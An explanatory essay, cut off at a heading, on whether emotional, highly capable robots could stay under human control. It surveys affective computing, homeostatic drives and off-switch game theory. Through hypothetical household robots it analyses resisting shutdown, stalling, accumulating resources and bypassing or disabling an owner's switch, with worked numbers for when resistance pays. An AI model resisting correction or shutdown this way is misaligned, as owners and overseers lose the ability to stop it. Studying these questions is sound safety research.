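# Whether highly intelligent robots with emotions could be kept under human control

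## What it means to control a robot with emotions

Engineers use "robot with emotions" to mean a machine whose internal states serve some of the functions that fear, attachment or frustration serve in people, or one whose face and voice make it seem to have such states. Researchers have been building both kinds since the 1990s. Controlling such a machine means being able to stop, correct or redirect it at will. Roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether people would keep that ability, especially over machines more capable than their designers, but they do not all define "emotion" or "control" the same way.

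A household robot might be halfway through the washing-up when its owner tells it to shut down for the night. The robot puts down the plate, lowers its head and says that it is afraid of being off and would like to finish first.

The objection might come from an *emotion-like drive*, an internal state that changes what the robot attends to, prefers or does, as fear does in a person, whether or not the robot feels anything. In that case, the robot's behavior would be a bigger problem for its owner than the spoken objection. A robot with a strong enough drive to stay on might comply tonight but shut itself in the garage at bedtime next week, without ever mentioning fear.

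Or the objection might be purely *emotional display*, meaning words, facial expressions, voice or movement that people read as emotion, whatever lies behind it. Perhaps a designer wrote the line because customers like a robot with some character, and the robot will power down two seconds later regardless. Nothing in the robot resists shutdown, but its owner might start letting it finish each night, so that after a month it stays on in the evenings because of her.

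*Felt emotion* is the conscious experience of an emotion such as fear. No experiment has established that a machine has it. If this robot did, the switch would work just as well, but the owner would have to ask whether she may press it, and for what reasons. A society could legally limit the use of such switches even though it remained fully able to use them.

Rosalind Picard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) engineer who named the field of affective computing, distinguishes three parts of human emotion in her MIT technical report *Affective Computing*: the emotional state, which nobody else can observe directly; its expression, which others use to guess at the state; and the experience, which the person consciously perceives. These usually occur together in people, so they are easy to confuse in machines, where they can occur separately. For years the Macintosh computer smiled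 whenever it started up successfully, as Picard points out in *Affective Computing: Challenges*, and hardly anyone took the smile for happiness. As an example of an emotional drive, she describes a film-studio robot with 61 separate ways of moving, some of which could damage it. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would steer it away from harmful movements, as fear steers an animal, and these would work even if nobody could see an expression on the robot's face.

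A robot that says it is afraid is displaying fear, but the statement alone is not evidence that it has an underlying drive, and a robot that says nothing may still have one.

### Four senses of control

"Control" also needs to be defined. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects several dozen published definitions of the control problem and of related terms such as alignment and AI safety. They range from building machines that "will not do nasty things" to people's ability to regain control of a situation when the normal way of instructing the system has failed. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" is more useful for sorting evidence.

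Under *explicit* control, the car stops as soon as the passenger asks, even in the middle of the highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at the gym without being asked, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

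The same four cases apply to a household robot that is told to switch off while holding a pan of hot oil. Under explicit control, the robot cuts its power immediately and drops the pan. Under implicit control, it puts the pan back on the stove before switching off. An aligned robot guesses that its owner wants quiet for a phone call, so it leaves the kitchen and works silently elsewhere. A robot with delegated control forms its own view of whether its owner is better off with it running.

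The more a robot relies on its own picture of what a person wants, rather than on the literal command, the more its emotional drives can distort what it does. A robot that is averse to being off has a conflict of interest if it also has to guess whether its owner really meant the command to switch off. Resistance is also hard to test for, because a robot that delays switching off to put down the oil it is carrying looks the same from outside as one that is stalling. Testers therefore have to rule out a sensible reason for the delay before concluding that the robot is resisting.

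If control means that people can stop, correct or redirect a system when they choose to, explicit and implicit control both qualify. Aligned control qualifies only if the system obeys when its owner insists ("no, I did mean off"). Delegated control does not qualify because, as Yampolskiy notes, the AI is then in control. He does not recommend explicit control, since people give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, and he argues that no arrangement offers both control and safety.

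Different kinds of evidence bear on different senses:

| Evidence | Sense of control it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Formal models of robots with an off switch | Explicit: does a command to stop still work, given what the robot prefers? |
| Proposals to build in guilt, empathy or care | Aligned, sliding into delegated if the robot's care overrides the request |
| Arguments about systems more capable than people | All four |
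| Experiments on emotion inside language models | Implicit and aligned: does the model do the task as its users meant it? |
| Experiments with overseers weaker than the system | Aligned, from the human side: can anyone tell whether the work is what they wanted? |
| Experiments with people who have to switch a robot off | Explicit, again from the human side: does the command ever come? |
| Records of deployed systems | Mostly explicit and implicit: did the system stop, and did it stay within its instructions? |

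### Some technical terms

A *reward* is a number that a training program assigns to what a system has just done, such as plus one for each clean plate and minus fifty for a broken one. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries things, and the training program adjusts it so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely next time. Rewards shape a system but don't necessarily become its goal, just as a person whose parents paid her to practise the piano may or may not grow up caring about money.

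A *utility function* belongs to theory more than to training. It assigns a number to every outcome according to how strongly an agent prefers it, and the theory then treats the agent as choosing whatever gives the highest utility on average. With utilities one can write down what alignment might mean. Yampolskiy quotes a definition by Worley: an AI, A, is aligned with a human, H, if for every pair of outcomes x and y,

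U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Under this condition, whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, so does the AI. Suppose the owner rates the robot staying on at 2 and being off at 5. The robot rates staying on at 3 and being off, as its owner asked, at 6. Both prefer the robot to be off, so it switches off. Suppose the robot now also fears being off, which lowers its rating of that option by 4, to 2. It then prefers to stay on, although it is no cleverer and its regard for the owner's request is unchanged.

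The definition gives odd results in some cases. A robot that assigns every outcome the same utility meets it, because its preferences never conflict with its owner's, but that robot also has no reason to obey her. A robot that prefers the blue sponge to the green one when its owner doesn't care fails to meet it, even though Worley's stated aim was to allow such preferences. Having compatible preferences and being stoppable are related, but neither guarantees the other.

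A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers make one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the program practises prediction on an enormous body of mostly human writing and learns much about how frightened, guilty or desperate people talk and behave. In *post-training*, the developers turn this general predictor into an assistant, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human ratings or automatic checks. Any emotion-like states it has are a by-product of this training, not something developers wrote in by hand, so researchers have to search for them.

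### Where the question came from

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the story *Runaround* (1942), are an early attempt to build control into the machine. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The third law causes the trouble in the story. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its self-protection. When a man casually orders it to fetch a chemical from a dangerous pool, the order and the self-protection balance, and the robot runs in circles round the pool. Its self-protection works as an emotion-like drive that interferes with an order, although Asimov does not describe the robot as afraid. Breazeal had much the same motive as the makers in the story for protecting the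 film-studio robot, which was costly and hard to repair.

HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is the best-known example of this worry. HAL murders most of the crew and then pleads with the surviving astronaut not to switch it off. According to Times Higher Education's *A HAL of a way to take the chip off Marvin's cold shoulder*, the scene embodies the fear of machines that become too human-like. HAL's drives lead it to kill, while its pleading is an outward display of emotion. The audience never learns whether HAL feels anything, and the astronaut disconnects it without finding out.

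Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) took HAL as its worst case, a computer that kills "ostensibly out of fear". The book covered all computing "that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", including software that only notices when a user is frustrated. Picard acknowledged the objection that computers run power plants and guide aircraft, so people may not want them to be able to get angry. She went ahead mainly because she thought that intelligent decisions depend on emotion. She also saw that people respond to very slight displays of emotion, as when someone winds up a toy dog, watches its tail wag and says that it likes us. In Stanford University experiments that she describes, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Computer science students did the same, even though they knew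 that the machine had no feelings to hurt.

Also in 1997, Picard asked whether anyone could build computers that feel empathy and "never bring about harm through their emotional reactions". *Thinking About Emotional Machines* (1998), a review in MIT Technology Review, called the question usefully disturbing but placed it where her work passed from science into science fiction. Picard did not expect a computer like HAL soon either, and told a reporter for The Independent's *On your wavelength* that there was no need to fear a computer with an agenda of its own.

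By then Breazeal was building Kismet, a robot with a limited agenda of its own. It was a mechanical head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes its design in detail. Three drives set its goals: to engage people, to engage toys, and occasionally to rest. Each drive was *homeostatic*, meaning it worked to keep a level within bounds, so too much stimulation was as bad as too little. When nobody was around, the social drive rose and the robot looked for faces. It tried to avoid anyone who came too close or moved too much.

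Kismet's emotions operated on a shorter timescale. Its software scored each significant event for arousal, pleasantness and whether to approach, on scales from −1250 to +1250. A toy that came too near too fast scored 1200 for arousal and −1000 on each of the other two scales. Scores like these fed into competing processes with names such as fear, anger and joy. The winning process set Kismet's facial expression and could trigger an action. Breazeal put "emotion" in quotation marks wherever she meant the analogy with animals, and she did not claim in her text that Kismet felt anything.

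Kismet could do little harm, since its strongest defence was to shut its eyes and turn away, but two features of its design matter for control. First, its sorrowful expression was meant to draw attention from people, and Breazeal describes the face as a signal to which a person responds in ways that promote the robot's "well-being". Kismet was therefore designed to influence people, though benignly. Second, it had a drive to rest. When this drive passed a threshold, Kismet went to "sleep" and its drives returned to normal. Depending on the design, an emotion-like drive can push a machine towards the off state or away from it.

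Ken Tomiyama, a roboticist at the Chiba Institute of Technology who works on robots for care homes, thinks the danger lies in free will rather than emotion. In *Virtual Emotion for Robot* (2018), a talk to an ethics meeting, he argued that a care robot needs only "virtual emotion", a function that lets people see and feel emotion in it. He thought a robot that really was angry or sad would be useless, dangerous or both. But he argued that emotions alone would not let a robot decide for itself what to do, because that takes *volition*, or free will. Once robots have volition, he claimed, they form an ecological system of their own and human ethics stops applying to them. He said that holding them to human ethics would mean treating them as slaves. He hoped that humans and robots could coexist by respecting each other's ethics.

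The weak step in Tomiyama's argument is the one from volition to a separate ethics. People apply the ban on murder to strangers with very different customs, and they restrain a dangerous dog without first deciding whether it has free will. Even if Tomiyama were right about the ethics, that would not determine whether the off switch works. His distinction between emotion and volition is also hard to apply to an actual machine. Kismet routinely selected one behaviour over another based on its drives, and it is unclear what a designer would have to add for that selection to count as volition.

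Commercial robotics has so far focused mostly on displaying emotion. At the 2026 Inclusion Conference in Shanghai, a demonstrator asked Yansyn-X2, a humanoid from the Chinese firm Yanxi Technology, to shed tears, and a few seconds later one rolled down its face. Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* relays the company's explanation that software determines from the words and tone of a conversation that sadness would be fitting, components under a silicone skin move the features, and a tiny pump system releases liquid at the corner of the eye. The robot cannot walk, and Phonandroid's *Ce robot humanoïde peut pleurer sur commande, c'est terrifiant* describes it as a proof of concept with no plans for sale. The demonstrator had explicit control, since he asked for a tear and got one, so any loss of control would have to come from the display's effect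 on the person watching.

The household robot at the sink would combine drives like Kismet's, a face like Yansyn-X2's, and far more competence than either. This raises two separate questions. The first is whether emotion, in any of its three senses, makes a machine harder or easier to control. A fear of being off would give the robot a reason to resist being switched off, but a drive to rest, or something like care for its owner, might make it more willing. The second is whether greater capability defeats control whatever the emotions are. If it does, a calm machine with no drives resembling fear could escape human control as surely as HAL did, and removing the emotions would not help.

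## Why build emotions into a robot, and what they change

Several theorists have argued that as robots become more capable, engineers will no longer be able to leave out emotions such as the fear of being switched off. They argue that an agent with many goals, little time and incomplete knowledge needs something that serves the same function as emotion in animals. If they are right, people will have to either control emotional machines or settle for simple ones.

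In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that human thinking never fully separates from feeling and almost always serves several motives at once, and that the AI programs of the day lacked both features. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of those programs, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a sketch of a mind that has both. This mind can attend to only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. For example, "walk to the 1400 block" repeatedly calls up "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection" until the walker arrives. Each subgoal needs a rule for stopping. It can stop when it has succeeded, done well enough, run out of time, or run out of methods to try. Simon called running out of time "impatience", which a simple timer could produce, and running out of methods "discouragement".

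A mind like this can meet several needs by queuing them or by following a fixed timetable, as people do with sleep. Simon said explicitly that such a system needs no special mechanism for emotion.

If a new goal always waits in the queue until the current one finishes, the delay can be fatal, for example when a car is approaching. Some of the mind's processing therefore has to monitor for urgent needs while the main task runs, and be able to interrupt it. Simon wrote that the interruption might come from a sudden noise or movement, a bodily need such as thirst that has passed its threshold, or a memory that arouses anxiety. He identified this interrupt system with much of what people call emotion, and he expected it mostly to help. Behaviour becomes disorganized only when the stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the response to it as well.

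Simon was explaining people, and he said that the capabilities of computers were not his subject. But a household robot would need an interrupt system too. Without one, it would finish the washing-up before obeying its owner's command to switch off. A stop command therefore has to work through the same mechanism that Simon linked with emotion, and control depends on which interruptions take priority. If a low-battery signal outranks the owner's stop command, the robot will finish charging first.

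Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, and Monica Croucher applied Simon's idea to machines. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) describes emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. When something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disturb processes that other motives have started. In *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) argued more sharply that agents with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world they largely cannot predict, need mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states".

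On this view, designers don't have to build worry into a robot. If a robot carrying plates hears a crash upstairs and its attention keeps returning to the crash, it is already in a state that works much like worry. Sloman thought that to *feel* the emotion, the robot would need extra machinery for monitoring itself. He thought nausea or being startled would require a body or a simulation of one, but disappointment at a failed mathematical proof would not, so his argument applies to software as well as robots.

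The physicist Claudius Gros went further and suggested that emotion may be necessary for any general intelligence. *Emotional control* (Gros, 2011) starts from what he calls the motivational problem. An agent has to choose one of countless possible actions with limited information, time and computing power. In principle, it could calculate which action best serves a single utility function covering its whole future, but Gros doubts that any machine, however fast, could do this in real time.

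According to Gros, the brain's shortcut is a second control system that runs alongside the fast firing of nerve cells. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through large volumes of tissue and slowly change how whole regions operate. They make an animal focused and decisive at one time, curious and easily distracted at another. Gros calls this *emotional control* and argues that it selects which utility function the brain uses at a given moment. For example, someone who tries to win at chess against a rival may try to lose to a small daughter without being too obvious about it.

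A robot whose emotions switch it between utility functions would be harder to control. If its owner checks that it stops on command when it is calm, she has tested it under only one utility function. If another takes over when the robot is under strain, her test is little evidence of how it will respond then, even though the order and the machine are the same.

Gros also observes that animals with richer behaviour seem to have richer emotions, and finds it "amusing to speculate" that superhuman intelligences would be "hyper-emotional". Simon's theory gives some reason to doubt this. He expected emotion to fade as a situation becomes familiar, much as a skilled cyclist has to interrupt a conversation to attend to the road less often than a beginner does. A machine that predicts events very well would meet few surprises. But Simon also thought that people learn new things to be alarmed by,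 especially about other people, so his theory does not settle whether greater intelligence would bring more emotion or less. Gros's comparison between species is also about how many moods an animal needs, not how strong they are, and an agent could have hundreds of mild moods.

### Emotion or a scheduler

The scheduler in an ordinary computer also chooses between tasks and drops one for another, but people don't call it emotional. It queues jobs, gives each a slice of time and lets a keystroke interrupt them.

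Gros imagined a bank of specialised programs with a layer on top that picks the right one for each problem, which he called a "placebo for the motivational problem". This layer can choose among tasks that people give it, but it cannot come up with its own goals. He conceded that this is no drawback in industry or in most other applications. To me, a household robot that takes its goals from people sounds like the better product for someone who wants to stay in charge of it.

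Gros's argument from scarce computing power also falls short, because it shows only that a capable agent has to approximate. Emotional control is one way to do that, and it works in mammals, but Gros has no other example of an advanced intelligence to compare them with. He thought it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait "emotionless in its corner" until its boss called. Chatbots cover an enormous range of subjects, yet they compute nothing until a request arrives. Whether they are emotionless is a separate question, which researchers have begun to examine through experiments on their internal activity.

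Other researchers define emotion so broadly that any autonomous agent would have it. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the field by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who equates a machine's emotions with its built-in costs and its predictions of how things will turn out. By this definition, a chess program that rates its position as bad has an emotion too, but an owner learns nothing new about the program by calling that rating fear. As a counterexample, the survey cites AlphaGo, which plays Go at a very high level with no emotional mechanism.

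In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) also criticises the loose use of the word "emotion" for programs in which a variable called "angry" or "frightened" switches on under set conditions and produces the matching behaviour. He had written one such program himself, with simulated robots that could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and he described it as only a teaching tool.

For control, the important difference between a scheduler and an emotion is how much of the robot's processing each one affects. If smoke moves "leave the kitchen" to the top of a robot's task list, an engineer can read the list and place "owner says stop" above everything on it. If smoke instead puts the robot into a state that changes what it notices, how far ahead it plans and how it values outcomes, that state also affects how the robot handles the stop command. No single entry on a list then fixes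 the command's rank. The need to set priorities is a good argument for interrupts but a much weaker one for the second design, which engineers have mostly pursued because they hope it will make machines learn better or get on better with people.

### How engineers build emotion into learning machines

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviews 52 papers and sorts them by what triggers an emotion and what the emotion does.

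Some designs draw on *appraisal theory* from psychology, which holds that an emotion results from judging an event against one's own concerns, such as whether it is new or matters to a goal. Programmers turn these judgements into formulas. One formula for relevance is 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal, so relevance rises from about 0.09 at a distance of ten to 0.5 at a distance of one. The choice of formula is fairly arbitrary. Different groups have computed an agent's sense of control from how often it has visited a place, from its record of success and failure, and in at least two other ways.

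Other designs are homeostatic, like Kismet's drives, and assign set points to variables such as energy or damage. Still others define emotions in terms of the learning process. Happiness is an outcome better than the agent expected, and fear of a situation is the worst value it has ever assigned to acting in that situation.

The designer then has to choose what the emotion affects. The most common choice is the reward, so that the agent works to raise its own happiness. An emotion can also be part of the agent's description of its situation. When the social robot Maggie becomes afraid, fear replaces its strongest drive in that description, and the robot learns separate habits for when it is afraid. Emotion can also steer memory and attention. Li and colleagues describe a memory network that tags what it stores with an emotional value and groups similar items together. It scored 51.1% and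 89.3% on two emotion-recognition datasets, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for versions without the tags. The tags improved recognition of other people's emotions, which is very different from having emotions.

Emotion can also act more subtly, by changing how the agent learns and plans. Von Haugwitz and colleagues set the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after each step of delay, to one minus fear. With fear at 0.1, a reward ten steps away keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its value. With fear at 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%. An owner could hardly reassure a robot that fearful by promising to switch it on again in the morning, but the robot would also have little reason to follow a long plan to avoid her.

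Emotion may also directly affect which action a robot chooses, as when high frustration makes it switch from one behaviour to another. Some designers build agents that compute emotions which can inform people about the agents' internal state but do not change their behaviour.

The 2017 survey describes a navigation system whose designers did not choose its emotions in advance. Williams and colleagues (2015) gave the system signals such as pain, novelty and progress, and trained two internal nodes to turn those signals into settings for the navigation program. One node came to respond to progress and control, and it sped the robot up. The other responded to pain and novelty, and it slowed the robot down. The researchers then named the nodes "happy" and "fear". Sloman's complaint could apply to these names, but the "fear" node does meet the definition of an emotion-like drive, and it arose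 because it was useful. Engineers might therefore build something like fear without intending to.

Other results need more caution. In Marinier and Laird's (2008) maze tests, an agent whose reward was computed from appraisals, such as suddenness and relevance to the goal, learned faster than an agent without them. However, Moerland and colleagues point out that the emotional agent also had an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the other agent lacked. That estimate alone could have helped it learn faster. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot did a physical task with a person. Users found the robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but it took significantly longer to finish than a neutral version.

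Moerland and colleagues found no case in which one group had rerun another group's test scenario, and many papers left out details needed to repeat the work. They sort the findings under faster learning, realistic emotions and better interaction with people, with no heading for whether an emotional agent still stops when someone tells it to.

### The arithmetic of a homeostatic drive

Homeostatic designs matter most for control, because they change how much an agent wants as well as what it wants. Let h be the current level of some variable, such as battery charge, and h* its set point. The *drive* D is the distance between them. With several variables, the designer gives each a weight and adds up the distances. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

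reward = D(before) − D(after).

Most agents in the 2017 survey use the plain distance, |h* − h|, but a designer can choose another measure. Squaring the distance makes large shortfalls much more urgent than small ones. With a set point of 100, a level of 60 gives a drive of 40² = 1,600 and a level of 80 gives 20² = 400, so moving from 60 to 80 gives a reward of 1,200. The table compares this with plain distance and with a *maximiser*, an agent whose reward is the increase in h.

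| Change in level | Reward, squared distance | Reward, plain distance | Reward, maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | +1,200 | +20 | +20 |
| 80 to 100 | +400 | +20 | +20 |
| 100 to 120 | −400 | −20 | +20 |

Both homeostatic agents stop at 100, while the maximiser continues for as long as there is more to get. The homeostatic agents' total reward is also limited. Each reward is the drop in drive at that step, so the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that starts at 60 under the squared rule can therefore never collect more than 1,600 in total, however long it runs. It also gains nothing by draining its battery on purpose just to refill it, because it loses as much reward by draining as it gets by refilling.

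The squared rule also determines which task the robot does first. Suppose the robot has a second variable for how tidy the kitchen is, with the same set point and weight, and its current value is 90. Tidying up completely would earn 10² = 100. With the battery at 60, charging to 80 earns 1,200, so the robot charges first. With the battery at 95, a full charge earns only 25, so the robot tidies. It switches between tasks without a separate rule for when to do so. This is a simple example of Gros's utility function of the moment, and the rule fits on one line that an engineer can read.

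### Bounded drives and the off switch

A robot that always gains from more charge has a reason to take the neighbour's electricity once it has used its owner's, but a robot with a set point has no such reason, at least not directly. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues' homeostasis benchmarks are also motivated by the hope of removing the incentive to keep acquiring more. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed giving machines something like homeostatic regulation. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the proposal, this would support "intrinsic motivation and self-preserving behaviour", and machines able to sense their own internal states and the emotions of others might not inevitably threaten people.

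Self-preserving behaviour may make a robot harder to switch off, depending on details that are easy to overlook. Suppose a robot with the squared battery drive counts only what it will experience while it is running. At a charge of 100, it has nothing more to gain, so it loses nothing by obeying an order to switch off. At 60, it could still gain 1,600 by staying on until it is fully charged. The same robot might therefore pass a shutdown test with a full battery but delay shutting down with a low one.

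Now suppose the robot also counts what happens while it is off. If its charge would drain from 100 to 80 overnight, switching off brings a penalty of 400, while spending the night beside the charger in the garage brings none. A drive to keep the kitchen tidy also gives it a reason to resist being switched off if the family cooks while it is off. A drive to rest, like Kismet's, gives it a reason to accept. A maximiser that can gain 20 at every step loses something by being off in all these cases, so the set point helps by removing some of the reasons to resist, though not all of them.

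A robot with a limited target can also have reason to take unlimited precautions. If a robot aims to keep its charge at 100, its penalty is the square of any shortfall, and a power cut would drop the charge to 60, then a 1% chance of a power cut carries an expected penalty of 16. A spare battery that lowers the chance to 0.1% reduces the penalty by 14.4, and a second spare that lowers it to 0.01% reduces it by another 1.44. Each further spare helps less, but the benefit never reaches zero. Unless collecting spares has some drawback for the robot, it has a reason to keep doing so, and to guard against a person who could switch it off just as it guards against power cuts.

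There is little evidence on how such drives affect capable machines. Li and colleagues report that iCub humanoid robots with battery sensors became more cautious and moved less as their power ran down, which they liken to anxiety. Yet their survey rates homeostatic drives for self-preservation as "Absent" from current systems. That seems too strong, given Kismet and the many homeostatic agents in the 2017 survey, though most of those agents ran in small simulated worlds. Li and colleagues favour emotions of limited strength, with an outside control that can suspend the emotional module when it no longer serves safety. They rate that control as absent too. It would be a second off switch, and if the module shapes the robot's preferences, the robot could have the same reasons to resist this switch as the first.

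Steve Omohundro argues in "The Basic AI Drives" that self-preservation follows from having almost any goal, even without emotions. For example, a robot that cares only about clean plates might have 40 dirty ones in the sink. It expects to wash 36 of them if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. It therefore prefers to stay on, although it has no fear, no battery drive and no interest in its own survival except as a way to get plates clean. "Drive" here means a conclusion that the robot reaches by working out consequences, whereas Kismet's drives were levels that rose and fell inside it.

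The argument applies only if the robot can predict that being switched off will affect the plates, which a simple dishwashing routine cannot do. Sloman similarly distinguishes an automatic escape reaction from the escape of a creature that understands the threat, and he warns that the two can look identical from outside. The robot's goal must also still be unmet when someone tells it to stop. A robot whose goal is to wash plates until told to stop achieves that goal by stopping. Computer scientists have built formal models to find out which goals and beliefs would make a robot accept being switched off.

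Still, Omohundro's case is harder for an engineer to deal with. If a robot resists shutdown because it fears being off, the engineer can look for that fear and reduce it. If it resists because its goal is to clean plates, there is no separate state to find, so she has to change the goal or how the robot responds to commands. Once the last plate is clean, that goal gives the robot no reason to stay on, but a fear of being off still would.

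## Whether a robot averse to shutdown would allow it

A robot that dislikes being off can still let its owner switch it off if it has a stronger reason to leave the decision to her. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed several designs that would either give the robot such a reason or make it indifferent to being switched off. Most of these designs come with proofs, and the disagreement is mainly about the proofs' assumptions.

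### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot and one by a person. The robot is considering some action and moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative, and the robot being off is worth 0.

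The robot in this game wants only what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it has only a belief about U. The person knows U. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative.

Suppose the household robot is about to scrub the dark coating off an old copper pan. Its owner might be delighted, or she might have spent years building up that coating. The following calculation is this reference's own, with made-up numbers. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that scrubbing is worth +50 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. Its options are then worth:

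- acting: 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30

Waiting does better because the owner will let the robot scrub if she wants a shiny pan and stop it if she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even if the robot is 99% sure she wants a shiny pan, the expected value of waiting (49.5) is slightly higher than that of scrubbing right away (49).

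Waiting is the better choice only if her decision depends on the pan. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 10, and the robot would do better to start scrubbing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random stop to a lightning strike, from which the robot would learn nothing about whether its plan was bad.

### Adding an aversion to being off

Suppose that the robot, unlike the one in the published game, dislikes being off because an emotion-like drive lowers its utility by c whenever it is off. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that it ends up off.

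| Choice | Value to the robot |
|---|---|
| Act | 10 |
| Wait | 30 − 0.4c |
| Switch itself off | −c |

Waiting is worth more than acting if 30 − 0.4c is more than 10, which is true when c is below 50. With an aversion of 20, waiting is worth 22 and the robot asks first. With an aversion of 60, waiting is worth 6 and the robot scrubs the pan without asking. A negative c means that the robot likes being off, as Kismet might because of its drive to rest. If c is below −50, the robot switches itself off without waiting. At −60, for example, being off is worth 60 and waiting is worth 54.

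An aversion to being off doesn't necessarily make a robot uncontrollable. The robot will still allow shutdown if its aversion, c, is below 50, the size of the harm that the owner would prevent by pressing the switch. If the owner never errs, this limit stays at 50 however confident the robot is, because the aversion only matters when the action is bad, and the robot then weighs 50 of harm to her against c to itself. The limit is therefore higher when the robot could do her more harm. If the worst it could do were a scratch worth −5, an aversion of 6 would be enough to make it bypass her.

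Real owners make mistakes. Suppose this one wrongly stops 20% of good actions. Before subtracting for the aversion, waiting is now worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 24, and the chance that the robot is switched off rises from 40% to 52%. The robot waits only if 24 − 0.52c is more than 10, so the limit on c falls from 50 to about 27. If her only mistake is sometimes failing to press the switch when she should, the limit stays at 50, but the switch protects her less.

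With these numbers, a tester who never makes a mistake can't tell a robot with no aversion to shutdown from one with an aversion of 40, because both wait for the tester's decision. If the same two robots go to a home where the owner wrongly stops a fifth of good actions, the robot with no aversion keeps waiting. For the other, waiting is now worth 3.2, and it starts acting without permission.

### Mistaken people and overconfident robots

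Even a robot that feels no fear may bypass people because it trusts its own judgement more than theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows better than the toddler what it should be doing.

They derive a formula for this trade-off. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

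σ² × S − |μ| × P.

P is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how much more likely she is to permit an action as it gets better for her. The robot has more incentive to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion either way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume a bell curve, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics for any belief and any pattern of human error.

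The danger is that the robot's confidence may be wrong. With the owner who wrongly stops 20% of good actions, if the robot is 90% sure about the pan rather than 60%, acting is worth 40 and waiting 36, so it bypasses her even with no aversion to shutdown. She would want that on average if 90% is the right figure, but if the robot has misjudged her taste in pans, it bypasses her when she most needs the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists overconfidence and human irrationality as the conditions under which the result degrades. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which recasts the game so that the person signals her preferences, also finds that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer.

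Designers could make robots less certain of what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a very uncertain robot is of little use, and becomes less useful the more actions it has to choose from. They recommend uncertainty that matches how much the robot really knows. I think that's the right aim, but designers would have to set the level correctly in advance, and the difficulty of that kind of task is why robots need an off switch.

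Accurate odds also don't help if the right goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raised this problem before the off-switch game existed. It describes a machine that is sure it should maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. The machine would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because none of the goals on its list makes drugging people wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of this kind to future work. They also pointed out that the person in their model is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide.

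*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, drops the assumption that the person can see everything relevant, and allows each side to know things that the other doesn't. For example, a robot might be carrying a smouldering toaster out of the house while its owner watches on a camera too blurry to show the smoke. She would switch the robot off, but a robot that cares only about her interests has a reason not to let her. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model of when people should check an agent's work, summarises the result as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

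Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoffs in such a model may still be a concern, because those payoffs may leave out some of what the person wants. The robot could be right to resist when the house would otherwise burn down. But an owner may reasonably prefer one that always stops, even if that occasionally means a toaster fire, because she can't tell from the camera whether the robot is right.

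### Making the robot indifferent

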